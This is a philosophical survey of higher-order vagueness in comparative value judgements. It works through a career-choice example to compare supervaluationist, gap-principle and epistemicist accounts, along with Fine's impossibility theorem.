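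One might reply that nobody needs five Ds. Someone choosing between S and B(60) can be told that B(60) is definitely better up to order four, and if Fine is right about our intuitions, we have little idea what to expect beyond that. But the result is still hard to accept for B(1000), which seems about as clear a case as there could be. If B(1000) is clearly better than S, it seems clear that it is clearly better, and it is hard to see where doubt could come in. The example also undermines the claim that 0.95 is inadmissible, which is true at 0.5 and definite up to order three, but not at order four, because 0.95 is admissible relative to 0.9.

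If the steps halve instead of staying constant, going from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 and so on as the weights move away from 0.5, the weights never reach 0.7 and B(17) is better than S at every order. However, 0.7 is now an exact limit on the weights that matter, and the account was meant to get rid of exact limits. Delia Graff Fara has argued on more general grounds that sharp boundaries come back at higher orders.

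### Steps of different sizes

A constant step also makes the accessibility relation symmetric, which affects how many orders of vagueness a sentence can have. Williamson's *On the structure of higher-order vagueness* (1999) defines vagueness at each order in a way that both supervaluationists and their opponents can use. Roughly, a sentence is vague at the first order if its truth value varies between sharpenings, and at the second order if the same is true of some sentence built from it with "definitely", "not" and "or". Higher orders allow "definitely" to be nested.

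Williamson argues that if accessibility is symmetric, a sentence that is vague at the second order is vague at every order. Symmetry makes DA equivalent to a longer sentence, "it is definite that it is not definite that DA is false". If DA is vague, so is the longer sentence, which belongs to a higher order. The same step then applies to the longer sentence, and so on through every order. Williamson leaves open whether accessibility is symmetric.

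Mahtani (2008) doubts that accessibility is always symmetric. In *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* she argues that "definitely" is itself vague, because it is vague how large a range of sharpenings a statement must survive to count as definite. The range is wide on a strict reading and narrow on a lenient one. In the career example, the step could be 0.2 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.1 at a weight of 0.65, so that 0.65 is accessible from 0.5 but 0.5 is not accessible from 0.65. Her argument is about Williamson's view of vagueness, but she thinks supervaluationists may be able to use it too if they can treat "definitely" as vague.

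*How vagueness could cut out at any order* (Dorr 2015) describes a model whose points are the numbers between 1 and 2. The points accessible from x are those within x/3 of it, so the permitted step grows smoothly as x increases. For every order, there is a sentence in this model that is vague at that order and precise at the next. A modest variation in the step is therefore enough to let vagueness stop at any order. It is hard to see how we could learn from our use of "better" how the step varies, so relative admissibility does not by itself settle how many orders of vagueness "better" has.

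### Stating the theory in vague words

These models represent vagueness but are all precise. The career example had an exact step and starting weight, and the table's first row depends on both. According to Williamson, a supervaluationist's model shouldn't have a special starting point, because on that theory no sharpening is the intended one.

Without a starting point, it is unclear which statements are true. Varzi distinguishes two ways of setting up the theory. On the first, a statement is true when it holds at every sharpening in the model. It is then not true that B(1000) is better than S, because the model contains weights very close to 1. On the second, we choose an initial set of sharpenings, and a statement is true when it holds at all of those. If the initial set runs from 0.4 to 0.6, it is true that B(12) is better than S but not true that B(12) is definitely better than S. That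 is odd, since D was meant to express truth on every admissible sharpening. We also have to say which sharpenings are in the initial set, which brings back the original problem.

Keefe avoids these choices in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) by allowing the metalanguage, the language she states her theory in, to be vague. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"*, quotes the argument she is answering, which also gave Broome's account its sharp boundary. According to this argument, any sentence either is or is not true on all complete and admissible specifications, so there must be a sharp line between the true sentences and the borderline ones.

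Keefe replies that the argument wrongly assumes "a precise and unique set of complete and admissible specifications". The phrase "complete and admissible specification" is vague, and there is no precise set of things it applies to, just as there is no precise set of tall things. She then treats "admissible" like any other vague word, by considering the different ways of making it precise.

One of Weatherson's two objections is that the argument never mentions sets, and that the supervaluationist has to accept a unique set anyway. However we make "admissible" precise, there is exactly one set of admissible specifications, so "there is exactly one such set" is true on every sharpening and therefore true.

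Keefe can grant this. Every sharpening of "admissible" picks out exactly one set, but they do not all pick out the same one, so no particular set is definitely the set of admissible sharpenings. Supervaluationists already say the same about the number of hairs that separates bald men from the rest. Anyone who finds that answer convincing for "bald" has no obvious reason to reject it for "admissible", but it will not persuade people who reject it for "bald".

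His other objection is that Keefe confuses a word with what the word is about. According to supervaluationism, truth depends on which specifications are admissible, not on which specifications the word "admissible" applies to. Weatherson concludes that the vagueness of the word is irrelevant, but this doesn't seem to follow. A sign that reads "Tall visitors should watch their heads" is about visitors, not the word "tall", but it is still vague who should watch their heads, because the sign uses a vague word. A definition of truth that uses "admissible" is vague for the same reason.

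A different worry is that a theory stated in vague words has not really been stated. Fine would ideally like a metalanguage in which every sentence is clearly true, clearly false or clearly indefinite. Keefe's definition does not provide one. Her theory gives no definite answer to whether it is true that B(11.2) is better than S.

Her comparison with "tall" suggests the reply that a word can be meaningful and useful without picking out an exact set. We don't usually complain that a sentence containing "tall" is meaningless. David Lewis made a similar point in 1973 about statements of what would have happened if things had been different. He explained them by the similarity between possible worlds, admitted that similarity is vague, and held that this vagueness matches the vagueness of the statements.

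The theory still settles many questions even though it is vague which sharpenings are admissible. Fine notes that the laws of classical logic hold on every complete and admissible specification, so doubt about whether a particular specification is admissible doesn't affect them. In the career example, B(8.1) is better than B(8) whichever weights we admit. As long as the admissible weights include some on each side of 0.5, neither S nor B(8) is definitely better than the other. Only cases near the edge, such as B(11.2), depend on exactly where the admissible weights end. A supervaluationist who thinks "definitely" is vague should expect those cases to be unsettled.

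Keefe has to give up explaining vagueness in terms that are not themselves vague. To explain why "admissible" is vague, she has to talk about admissible ways of making "admissible" precise, so her explanation always contains the vague word. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know how to reason with vague words, but it matters more to someone who hoped that supervaluationism would show how vague language arises from precise ingredients.

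It is also unclear how much of this vagueness we can express with D. Williamson cites Keefe as one of the supervaluationists who deny that we can expect to measure D's vagueness with D itself. If they are right, we may learn about the model from the table of orders without learning much about "better". Williamson answers that it is not obviously inconsistent or unintelligible to suppose that it is indefinite whether something is definite. Someone who has to choose between S and B(11.2) seems to be in that position, and "definitely" is the natural word for describing it.

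## Arguments that a sharp boundary returns at higher orders

In the constant-step example, no judgement that trades adventure against income stayed definite at every order. When the steps halved, some judgements stayed definite, but the weights had an exact limit at 0.7. Two general arguments suggest that these results are not accidents of the two simple models. Delia Graff Fara's argument concerns what a supervaluationist must say about a long series of small steps. The other concerns whether the collection of statements that are definite at every order can have a blurred edge.

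### Gap principles

Suppose we line up secure careers in order of pay, each paying a few kronor less than the one before. There seems to be no sharp line between those that are better than S and those that are not. Supervaluationists explain this by saying that borderline careers lie in between, so no career that is definitely better than S comes immediately before one that is definitely not better. Fara (2003), in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness*, calls this kind of claim a gap principle and notes that philosophers widely agree that such a gap exists, even when they disagree about what "definitely" means.

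It seems just as hard to find a sharp line between the careers that are definitely better than S and the rest, so the same explanation should apply there. No career that is definitely definitely better comes immediately before one that is definitely not definitely better. If there is vagueness at every order, there is a gap principle for every number of repetitions of "definitely".

When the admissible weights were fixed at 0.4 to 0.6, the gap principle for "better" held, because borderline careers separated the definitely better ones from the definitely worse ones. The gap principle for "definitely better" failed, because B(11.01) was definitely definitely better than S, while B(11) was definitely not definitely better than S. A supervaluationist who wants to avoid the sharp boundary that Broome accepted therefore also needs the gap principle for "definitely better".

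Fara's argument also uses a rule, D-introduction, which lets us infer Dp from p. For a supervaluationist, p is true when it is true on every admissible sharpening, which is also what Dp means. Fara thinks a sentence cannot be true without it also being true that the sentence is true. The rule is weaker than the statement "if p, then Dp", which would have to hold on each sharpening separately and fails when p is true on only some admissible sharpenings.

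Four careers are enough to show the reasoning. Career 1 pays the most and career 4 the least. P1 is the statement that career 1 is better than S, P2 that career 2 is better than S, and so on. We assume P1 and not-P4.

1. Not-P4, by assumption.
2. D(not-P4), from line 1 by D-introduction.
3. Not-DP3, from line 2 and the gap principle for "better". If career 3 were definitely better, it would sit next to a career that is definitely not better.
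4. D(not-DP3), from line 3 by D-introduction.
5. Not-DDP2, from line 4 and the gap principle for "definitely better".
6. D(not-DDP2), from line 5 by D-introduction.
7. Not-DDDP1, from line 6 and the gap principle for "definitely definitely better".
8. P1, by assumption.
9. DDDP1, from line 8 by three uses of D-introduction.
10. Lines 7 and 9 contradict each other.

The argument is the same for a series of a thousand careers, except that it needs 999 gap principles instead of three. Fara describes someone who holds the first item of a series in the left hand and the last in the right. Each gap principle forces the right hand to move at least one place to the left to find a suitable borderline case. Four careers require three such moves, but only two careers lie between the hands.

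The constant-step example satisfies all the gap principles, provided the careers are close enough in pay. It avoids the contradiction because none of its secure careers is better than S at every weight, so P1 cannot be used as a premise.

Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, reached a similar contradiction using only the gap principle for "definitely better". His argument uses a rule called DEF, on which anything that follows from statements that all begin with "definitely" is itself definite. Suppose it is definite that career 4 is not definitely better than S. Now assume, for contradiction, that career 3 is definitely better than S. By DEF, career 3 is definitely definitely better, which the gap principle rules out given the supposition about career 4. So career 3 is not definitely better, and by DEF this is definite. The same steps apply to careers 2 and 1.

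Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, explains that this reasoning is too strong for supervaluationists because it applies DEF to an assumption that it later withdraws, a point he credits to Richard Heck. That step is safe only if whatever is definite is definitely definite, which most believers in higher-order vagueness deny. Fara's argument is harder to resist because it applies D-introduction only to lines already derived from the premises.

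### Regional validity

A valid argument preserves truth, so someone can give up D-introduction by changing the kind of truth that validity has to preserve. Cobreros compares three definitions:

- **Local validity** preserves truth at each single sharpening.
- **Global validity** preserves truth at all the sharpenings in a model taken together.
- **Regional validity** preserves truth at all the sharpenings that are admissible relative to a given one.

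D-introduction is not locally valid, since B(8) is better than S at a weight of 0.45 but not definitely better. Varzi defends local validity, though he says global validity is far more popular. Cobreros objects that every statement is either true or false at a single sharpening, so truth at a sharpening does not allow for statements that are neither.

If validity is global, D-introduction holds and Fara's argument works. But Cobreros thinks supervaluationists should reject global validity because it makes truth precise. A statement either holds at every sharpening in the model or it doesn't, so "true" can't have borderline cases. Supervaluationists who think "definitely" is vague should want "true" to be vague as well.

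D-introduction fails on regional validity, where truth can differ from one sharpening to another. In the constant-step example, "B(12) is better than S" is regionally true at 0.5 because it holds at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. But "B(12) is definitely better than S" is not regionally true at 0.5, because a weight of 0.7 is admissible at 0.6, and S is better than B(12) at 0.7.

Fara's remark about truth still counts against this result, which allows p to be true when "it is true that p" is not. Cobreros replies that p and not-Dp can never be regionally true together, so nobody has to say "p, but it isn't true that p". He also thinks supervaluationists should expect D-introduction to fail. They already deny that whatever is definite is definitely definite, and he suspects that the intuition behind D-introduction also makes "if Herbert is bald, he is definitely bald" tempting.

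Cobreros then shows that the gap principles can all be regionally true together. He also wants the ends of the series to be definite at every order. A man with no hair is surely bald at every order, and a solution that denied this would be misguided. The model below adapts his to the careers. Career 1 is better than S at every sharpening, and career 4 is better than S at none. Every sharpening is admissible relative to itself.

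| Sharpening | Is career 2 better than S? | Is career 3 better than S? | Other sharpenings admissible relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | no | b |
| b | yes | yes | c, d |
| c | yes | no | none |
| d | yes | yes | none |

The three gap principles that Fara's argument needs all hold at both a and b, so they are regionally true at a. For example, the gap principle for "definitely better" rules out career 2 being definitely definitely better while career 3 is definitely not definitely better. It holds at a because career 2 is not better there, and at b because career 3 is definitely better on one admissible sharpening, d.

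*Vagueness and Language Use* (Égré and Klinedinst 2011) contains both this proposal and a chapter by Fara on the same idea, *Truth in a Region*. Changing the definition of validity doesn't completely remove the conflict, because Fara's argument doesn't need D-introduction. Lines 2, 4 and 6 use the rule only to put a D in front of the previous line. If not-P4 and the gap principles are definite at every order, those Ds can be added without the rule, because anything that follows from definite truths is definite. Wright calls this principle indisputable and warns against confusing it with DEF. If P1 is also definite at every order, so is line 9, and the contradiction returns on all three definitions of validity.

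So at least one gap principle in Cobreros's model must fail to be definite at some order. The gap principle for "definitely better" fails at c, because only c is admissible relative to c, and at c career 2 is better than S and career 3 is not. The principle is definitely true at a, because only a and b are admissible relative to a. But c is admissible relative to b, so the principle is not definitely true at b, and therefore not definitely definitely true at a.

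Cobreros can probably accept this. He thinks clear borderline cases are usually hard to point to, and that people's disagreement about a case is often better evidence that it is borderline than their agreement that it is. On his view, a career can be borderline for both "definitely better" and "definitely definitely better" without being definitely borderline for either, so the right hand doesn't have to keep moving. But the gap principles were supposed to explain why we find no sharp line anywhere, and they explain this less well if they stop being definite at some order.

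### Rejecting the gap principles

Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, keep D-introduction and global validity and reject the gap principles. But they can't say that the gap principle for "better" is false, because then some career definitely better than S would come immediately before one definitely not better, and there would be no borderline careers.

Incurvati and Schlöder distinguish rejecting a statement from asserting its negation. Someone can reject "B(8) is better than S" because the case is borderline, without asserting that B(8) is not better. They reject the gap principle in the same way, without asserting its negation. Instead, they adopt a rule against asserting, of any particular pair of neighbours, that one is definitely better than S and the next is definitely not better.

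Elia Zardini has argued that the gap principles follow from the existence of borderline cases, without using D-introduction. If a definitely better career came immediately before a definitely not better one, there would be no borderline careers. But there are borderline careers, so there is no such pair, which is what the gap principle says.

Incurvati and Schlöder reply that, on global validity, deriving a contradiction from an assumption does not always entitle us to assert the assumption's negation. "Career 3 is better than S, but not definitely better" leads to a contradiction by D-introduction. If we could then assert its negation, and do the same for "career 3 is not better than S, but not definitely not better", career 3 could not be borderline. Williamson objects that qualifying the ordinary rules of reasoning in this way makes unreasonable demands on reasoners.

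This restriction is not enough by itself. Incurvati and Schlöder also deny that "definitely A" and "definitely, if A then B" together imply "definitely B" at every sharpening. Someone who asserts the first two may still infer the third, but the statement "if the first two hold, so does the third" can fail. Their example is pink, which they describe as a red hue of low saturation. A colour might fail to be definitely "red and low in saturation" because of some combination of the two, without committing us to saying which one it definitely lacks.

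To allow this, they give each sentence its own set of relevant sharpenings. This is a large change, because which sharpenings of "better" are admissible would then depend on the sentence. "B(12) is better than S" and "B(12) is better than S and B(13) is better than S" could have different admissible sets. If a conjunction and its parts shared a set, the conjunction would be definite whenever both parts were. Cobreros's reply changes less, since it keeps one admissible set at each sharpening and gives up only an inference that higher-order vagueness already made doubtful.

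### Statements that are definite at every order

Most people will think that B(1000) is better than S at every order. As pay falls, careers eventually fail to be better than S at some order. If there is an exact point at which this first happens, there is a sharp boundary, even if "better", "definitely better" and "definitely definitely better" are all vague.

The answer depends on principle B, named after L. E. J. Brouwer, which says that every truth is definitely not definitely false. The principle requires admissibility between sharpenings to be symmetric. If p is true at a sharpening w, and a sharpening x is admissible relative to w, then symmetry makes w admissible relative to x, so p can't be definitely false at x.

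Let E be the statement that a certain career is better than S at every order. E combines P, DP, DDP and so on without end.

1. If E is true, DE is true. Each statement on the list is definite, because the list also contains that statement with one more D in front. If every part of E is definite, so is E.
2. Suppose E is false. Then not-E is true, and by principle B it is definite that DE is false.
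3. By step 1, E is false wherever DE is false. So it is definite that E is false.
4. E is therefore either definitely true or definitely false.

So if principle B holds, "better than S at every order" has no borderline cases. As pay falls, careers stop satisfying it at an exact point, which is the same on every admissible sharpening.

A model with shrinking steps shows where the boundary comes from. In this model, two weights v and w, with v the smaller, are mutually admissible when w is at most (v + 0.7)/2 and v is at least (w + 0.3)/2. An upward step covers at most half the remaining distance to 0.7, and a downward step at most half that to 0.3. The relation is symmetric, so principle B holds. The table gives the results from a starting weight of 0.5.

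| Order | Weights that matter | B(y) is better than S when y is | S is better than B(y) when y is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | above 11 | below 6 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.65 | above about 13.1 | below about 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.325 to 0.675 | above about 14.5 | below about 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.3125 to 0.6875 | above 15.2 | below about 4.7 |
| every order | all between 0.3 and 0.7 | 16 or above | about 4.6 or below |

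"Definitely better than S" is vague here because the salary at which it begins to apply depends on the weight. But starting from any other weight between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the same last row. B(16) is better than S at every order, while B(15.9) is better only up to order seven. The weights strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 are exactly those that can be reached from 0.5 by a chain in which each weight is admissible relative to the one before, so they again form a crisp set.

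The gap principles also fail in this model. If B(16) and B(15.9) are neighbours in the series, the gap principle for "better" with nine Ds in front of it is false at 0.5. This is because "B(16) is better" is true there with ten Ds in front of it, and it is definite that "B(15.9) is better" is not true with nine. With constant steps, the gap principles survived, but no claim that involved a trade-off was definite at every order. With shrinking steps, some of these claims are definite at every order, but a gap principle fails. By Fara's argument, no model can avoid both results if its gap principles are definite at every order whenever they are true.

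The supervaluationist rejected exact limits on the admissible weights because no fact about adventure or income could explain them. The boundary at 16 has the same problem, since no such fact explains why the steps should approach 0.7 and not 0.71. One might call this boundary harmless because nobody uses "better at every order" in ordinary life, and it does less damage than a sharp boundary for "better", because it doesn't tell anyone which job to take.

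### Denying principle B

Andrew Bacon contends that arguments for a sharp boundary of this sort depend on principle B, and that vagueness can persist at every order if we reject it. An example with four weights, 0.45, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, shows how. Relative to 0.5, the admissible weights are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6. Relative to 0.6, they are 0.6 and 0.7. Relative to 0.45, only 0.45 is admissible, and relative to 0.7, only 0.7 is.

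At 0.45, B(12) is better than S at every order, but at 0.5 it is not, because 0.6 is admissible relative to 0.5, 0.7 is admissible relative to 0.6, and S is better than B(12) at 0.7. Some weights admissible relative to 0.5 make "B(12) is better than S at every order" true and others make it false, so that sentence is borderline at 0.5.

This requires truths that are definitely false on some admissible sharpening. At a weight of 0.5, B(7) is not better than S, but at 0.45 it is definitely better. This is easier to believe if, as Mahtani suggested, the range of admissible weights can be wider at one weight than at another.

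Denying principle B still leaves step 1 of the argument in place, so "better at every order" is definitely true wherever it is true. It can therefore be borderline only where it is false, and no career can be a definite borderline case of it. If a career were definitely borderline, it would definitely not be better at every order, and then it would not be borderline.

The second consequence is that, even without principle B, the gap principle for "better at every order" can't be definite at every order in a finite series with clear cases at both ends. Wright's argument needed whatever is definite to be definitely definite. Critics could reject this for ordinary "definitely", but it is guaranteed for "better at every order". If the gap principle is definite at every order, and so is the claim that career 4 is not better at every order, then the same claim follows for career 3, then career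 2, and finally career 1, which contradicts career 1 being a clear case of "better". Anyone who denies principle B can therefore avoid an agreed boundary, but can't claim it is definite at every order that no boundary exists.

Susanne Bobzien holds that every borderline case is borderline at every order, and that whatever is definite is definitely definite. Suppose the only weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. All three are admissible relative to 0.5, but only 0.4 is admissible relative to 0.4, and only 0.6 relative to 0.6. At 0.5, B(7) is a borderline case, since it is better than S at 0.4 and worse at 0.5 and 0.6. But it is not definitely borderline, because it is definitely better at 0.4 and definitely worse at 0.6. For the same reason, it is not definitely a borderline borderline case, and so on at every higher order.

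Vagueness then continues at every order without needing new careers for each one, so a finite series has enough. But on this view there are no definite borderline cases. Nobody can truly say that B(8) is definitely borderline, even though it is in the middle of the zone. If the person choosing may take either job only when the case is borderline, it is never definite that they may take either. Bobzien also has to reject the gap principle for "definitely better" at some order, since Wright's argument works once definite truths are definitely definite. She says "better" seems to have no sharp line because nobody can tell where the borderline zone starts or ends.

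Philosophers who find all of these consequences too hard to accept may question the traditional view that a vague word has borderline cases and draws no knowable sharp boundaries. Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, rejects this view partly because it implies higher-order vagueness.

### Fine's impossibility theorem

Each of these arguments assumes a particular way of saying that a series has no sharp line. Perhaps another statement would avoid the trouble. In *The Impossibility of Vagueness* (2008), Fine asks whether any statement could. It would have to meet two conditions:

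- It must be compatible with applying the vague word at one end of the series and denying it at the other.
- It must be incompatible with every sharp description of the series, meaning every description that says incompatible things about two neighbours.

Fine proves that, under very general assumptions, no statement or set of statements in a propositional language with D meets both conditions. The argument is short for a supervaluationist who keeps global validity, and so D-introduction. Let I be any statement meant to express the lack of a sharp line. By the first condition, I, P1 and not-P4 are jointly consistent.

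We then try adding P2. If this causes no contradiction, we keep P2 and try P3. If P3 causes no contradiction either, we have both P3 and not-P4. Career 3 is then better than S and career 4 is not, which is a sharp description that I does not exclude.

Suppose instead that P2 can't be added. Then, for some number of Ds, it follows that P2 with that many Ds in front is false. If it didn't follow, some sharpening could make P2 definite at every order, and we could have added P2. So career 1 is better than S, and career 2 is, say, not definitely definitely better. Those descriptions are incompatible, because D-introduction lets us infer "definitely definitely better" from "better". So I again fails to exclude a sharp description. The same reasoning applies if we can't add P3.

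This result is more general than Fara's because it doesn't assume the gap principles. It applies to any other statement a supervaluationist might offer in their place, however many Ds it contains. Cobreros can resist this derivation, since it uses D-introduction, but he then has to say which of the theorem's conditions he rejects.

Fine took the result as a reason to rethink what vagueness is. Fine (2017) treats indeterminacy as belonging to a range of cases, such as a series of men each with slightly more hair than the last, and not to any single case. In his new logic, it is contradictory to deny "Herbert is bald or he is not", but it can be consistent to deny that this holds for both Herbert and James. This removes the use of D on which the theorem relied, but it also gives up the classical logic that supervaluationism was supposed to protect. The new logic would no longer guarantee "B(8)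 is better than S or it is not, and B(7) is better than S or it is not".

The new logic may also work only because its language lacks a negation that obeys reductio ad absurdum, the rule that lets us deny whatever leads to a contradiction. Ditter (2020), in *Fine on the Possibility of Vagueness*, proves another impossibility result for any extension of the language that includes such a negation. Fine's solution to the paradox of small steps also fails in these extensions. To keep his account, Fine would have to explain why we can't add such a negation, although many people think that ordinary "not" already obeys this rule.

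## Three defences of a sharp boundary

Every attempt to blur the edge of the admissible set has had drawbacks, so we should consider whether a sharp edge is acceptable. Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries, and that we find this hard to believe only because nobody can locate them. Others think the demand for a blurred edge comes from misunderstanding borderline cases. The sharp edge may also belong only to the mathematics that philosophers use to represent "better", just as a frontier drawn on a map has a thickness that the real frontier lacks.

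### A boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have exact boundaries, and that they are vague because nobody can find out where those boundaries are. Williamson's 1994 book is its best-known defence. On this view, one particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. Likewise, "B(8.3) is better than S" is either true or false, although no amount of thought about the two careers will show which.

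Williamson argues that it is contradictory to treat a borderline sentence as neither true nor false. Suppose "Herbert is bald" is such a sentence. It is true just when Herbert is bald, so since it is not true, he is not bald. It is false just when he is not bald, so since it is not false, it is not the case that he is not bald, which contradicts the first conclusion. Supervaluationists reject the inference from "not true" to "not bald", since for them a sentence can fail to be true without its negation being true.

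An epistemicist must also explain why nobody can find the boundary. Williamson argues that knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone who looks round a stadium and guesses that exactly 20,000 people are there may be right, but doesn't know it, because they would have made the same guess if there had been 19,990. With vague words, the margin concerns language. The boundary of "bald" depends on how speakers use the word, and slightly different use would have moved it without anyone noticing. Someone who correctly calls a man just inside the boundary bald would have said the same if the boundary had left him outside. They are right by luck, so they don't know that he is bald.

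In the career example, suppose the correct weight on adventure is exactly 0.5, so that B(8) ties with S and every secure career that pays more is better than S. Suppose also that usage could easily have fixed any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the same margin applies around every other weight. A person can then know that a secure career is better than S only if its income score is above 11, and can know that they know it only if the score is above 16.

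These are the figures from the constant-step example, but they are easier to accept when "definitely" means "knowably". A supervaluationist had to say that it is not definite at order five that B(1000) is better than S. An epistemicist says only that nobody has five layers of knowledge that B(1000) is better, and can still hold that it is. Fara's contradiction doesn't arise either, because epistemicists reject her rule of D-introduction, which would now let us infer from any truth that someone could know it.

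In 2018, Edmund Tweedy Flanigan and John Halstead applied epistemicism to hard comparisons of value. They argued that if hard cases are borderline cases of vague comparatives, and if epistemicism is true, then the items in small-improvement cases are comparable. In their example, neither Francis, a painter, nor Kate, a musician, seems more creative than the other, and this doesn't change if one of Francis's frescoes is made slightly more creative. On their view, if neither is more creative, the two are exactly equal, and then the improved Francis is more creative than Kate. At least one premise of the small-improvement argument is therefore false, though nobody can know which. On this view, people who conclude that there is no ranking wrongly infer this from not knowing what the ranking is.

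Epistemicism doesn't imply this by itself. As Broome pointed out, an epistemicist could believe in a zone of incomparable careers whose exact ends nobody can know. Flanigan and Halstead give two arguments against such a zone. First, if one career in the zone were exactly as good as S, every other career in the chain would be better or worse than S, so there would be no zone. If no career in the zone were exactly as good as S, we could know that. But people who can't settle a comparison don't seem certain that the two items are not equal.

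This argument is not very strong. If all the careers are comparable, only one salary makes the secure career tie with S. Someone considering a particular job should then be nearly certain that it does not tie, so the two views predict almost the same state of mind.

Their second argument starts from the principle that if one person is creative and another is not, the first is more creative than the second. According to epistemicism, there is an exact point at which a person becomes creative. Suppose Elton is just above it, Freddie is just below it, and they are creative in quite different ways. They are a hard case for comparison, but the principle implies that Elton is more creative. So some pairs inside the supposed zone of incomparability are ranked. The argument counts equally against Chang's parity, since she would say that Elton and Freddie are on a par.

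Flanigan and Halstead accept that the principle has exceptions. For example, it seems nonsensical to call a dead man "deader" than a living one. Gustafsson also defends a theory of population ethics on which some lives are "blank" (neither good, bad nor neutral) and a good life need not be better than a blank one. Flanigan and Halstead reply that this theory is controversial, and that they need the principle to hold only for some things that we compare in value.

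Anyone who believes in gaps has a more general reason to doubt the principle. Suppose one career is better than another if it has the higher total at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and that otherwise neither is better. Call a career "good" if it is better than a benchmark that scores 7.9 for adventure and 2 for income. S scores 8 and 2, so it is good. B(8) is not good, because at 0.6 its total is 4.4 and the benchmark's is 5.54. Yet S is not better than B(8), because at 0.4 B(8) has the higher total, 5.6 to 4.4. So the principle fails for "good", and it fails in the same way for many other benchmarks.

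A believer in parity can therefore reject the principle without inventing an ad hoc exception. It still sounds odd to say that Elton is creative and Freddie is not, but that Elton is no more creative than Freddie. How strongly the argument counts against parity depends on how that oddness weighs against the reasons for believing in gaps.

Flanigan and Halstead also argue that their rivals cannot object to sharp boundaries, because their own theories have them. Broome accepted one between "better" and "neither true nor false", and Chang's theory seems to have one between "better" and "on a par". It is as hard to say where those boundaries lie as where "better" stops. If Broome and Chang answer that the boundaries exist but cannot be known, they are epistemicists about the second order, and it is unclear why they should not be epistemicists about the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy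 makes a similar point about truth: a theorist who avoids a line between the true and the false will need one between the true and whatever comes next.

This is a good argument against anyone who keeps a crisp admissible set and rejects epistemicism because its boundaries are incredible. It has less force against Keefe, who treats "admissible" as vague. Flanigan and Halstead reply that supervaluationists must accept a knowable sharp boundary somewhere. But even in the shrinking-step model, which has a boundary at every order, nobody could discover from how people use "better" that the steps approach 0.7 rather than 0.71.

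### What could fix the boundary

The main objection to epistemicism is that nothing seems to fix an exact boundary. People hesitate over B(8), disagree about it and change their minds. It is hard to see how this behaviour could make 0.5 the correct weight on adventure and 0.5001 incorrect.

Williamson agrees that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, but he denies that we should expect to see how. Nobody has a method for calculating a word's meaning from its use. The dependence may be so complicated that tiny differences in use shift the boundary in ways nobody could trace. If so, our failure to see what fixes the boundary is not good evidence that nothing does.

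Williamson also suggests what might happen when a word's use does not settle whether it applies. Wright describes a made-up word, "pearl", due to John Foster, with two rules. Anything that has a certain chemical make-up and appearance and forms naturally inside an oyster is a "pearl", and nothing without that make-up and appearance is. The rules do not settle whether artificial pearls count. Williamson thinks that if the word means anything, artificial pearls are not "pearls", simply because nothing is sufficient to make them so.

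A default like this gives "pearl" an exact boundary without any hidden facts, but it would not help Flanigan and Halstead. Nothing in our use of "better" seems sufficient to make B(8) better than S, worse than S, or equally good. If each of those claims were false by default, B(8) and S would be incomparable, and the zone of incomparability would have exact ends. To get a complete ranking, Flanigan and Halstead must rely on Williamson's other reply, that use fixes the boundary in a way nobody can trace.

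The word "better" raises a further difficulty. It hardly matters if an accident of usage decides whether Herbert counts as bald. But which of two careers is better is supposed to bear on which one to choose, and it would be strange if the answer depended on an accident of usage. An epistemicist could say instead that the exact ranking is a fact about value itself, which would exist however people spoke. But then the epistemicist can no longer explain why nobody can know the ranking by pointing out that usage could easily have been different. Broome's critics can raise the same objection to his boundary at 11, so it gives no reason to prefer his sharp boundary to an epistemicist's.

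### Whether the edge has to be blurred

A second way to defend a sharp boundary is to deny that there was ever a good reason to want a blurred one. Wright thinks philosophers believe in higher-order vagueness because they picture borderline cases as a third category between two others, as purple lies between red and blue. On this picture, if purple had sharp edges, red would have one too, so the edges of the third category need borderline cases of their own, and so on without end. He calls this the Buffering view.

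Dummett's example of the "eminence" seemed to support this picture. He expected that a new word for the cases between hills and mountains would itself be vague. Wright asks how anyone can be so sure of that without trying it, and answers that we already know the instruction for using the word gives us too little to go on. We must first pick out the borderline cases, and all that marks them is that we can't form a stable view about whether they are hills or mountains. We are like someone who has half understood a rule and can predict that they will make mistakes with it. On his view, the new word would be unclear because we have no settled concept to attach it to, rather than because a third category has fuzzy edges.

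On this account, calling a case borderline is a judgement about ourselves. "B(8) is borderline" means that people who compare B(8) with S struggle to reach a view or do not stick to one, whereas "B(12) is better than S" is about the two jobs. Wright concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the line between "better" and "borderline" is vague, because the two words do not classify the same things.

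He also argues that the Buffering view can't explain how a series changes smoothly. Suppose we describe the careers in order of pay and want no abrupt change between neighbours. If "borderline" excludes "better", the step from the last better career to the first borderline one is abrupt. If it doesn't, calling a career borderline leaves open whether it is also better, and so whether a change has taken place. The change is gradual only if some careers in the middle are neither better nor worse. But these form a third category after all, which needs its own buffers. The series is finite, so we eventually run out of careers to act as buffers.

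Wright thinks this difficulty is not specific to vagueness. No vocabulary can fully describe every stage of a smooth change without giving neighbouring stages incompatible descriptions. If we only want to avoid conflicts between neighbours, precise words will do. Suppose Johnny grows from 5 feet to 6 feet. We can say at one stage that he is exactly 5 feet tall, at the next that he is 5 feet tall give or take an inch, at the next that he is exactly 5 feet 1 inch tall, and so on. No two neighbouring descriptions conflict, and none is vague.

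The claim about classifying different things seems the least secure part of Wright's case. "Is a career that people struggle to compare with S" is about people, but it is also true of some careers and not of others, so we can go through the secure careers and ask where people begin to struggle. The struggle presumably begins gradually, and Wright would have to say that this is ordinary vagueness in a word about people's reactions. That may be right, but it leaves someone choosing between S and B(11.2) about as unsure as before.

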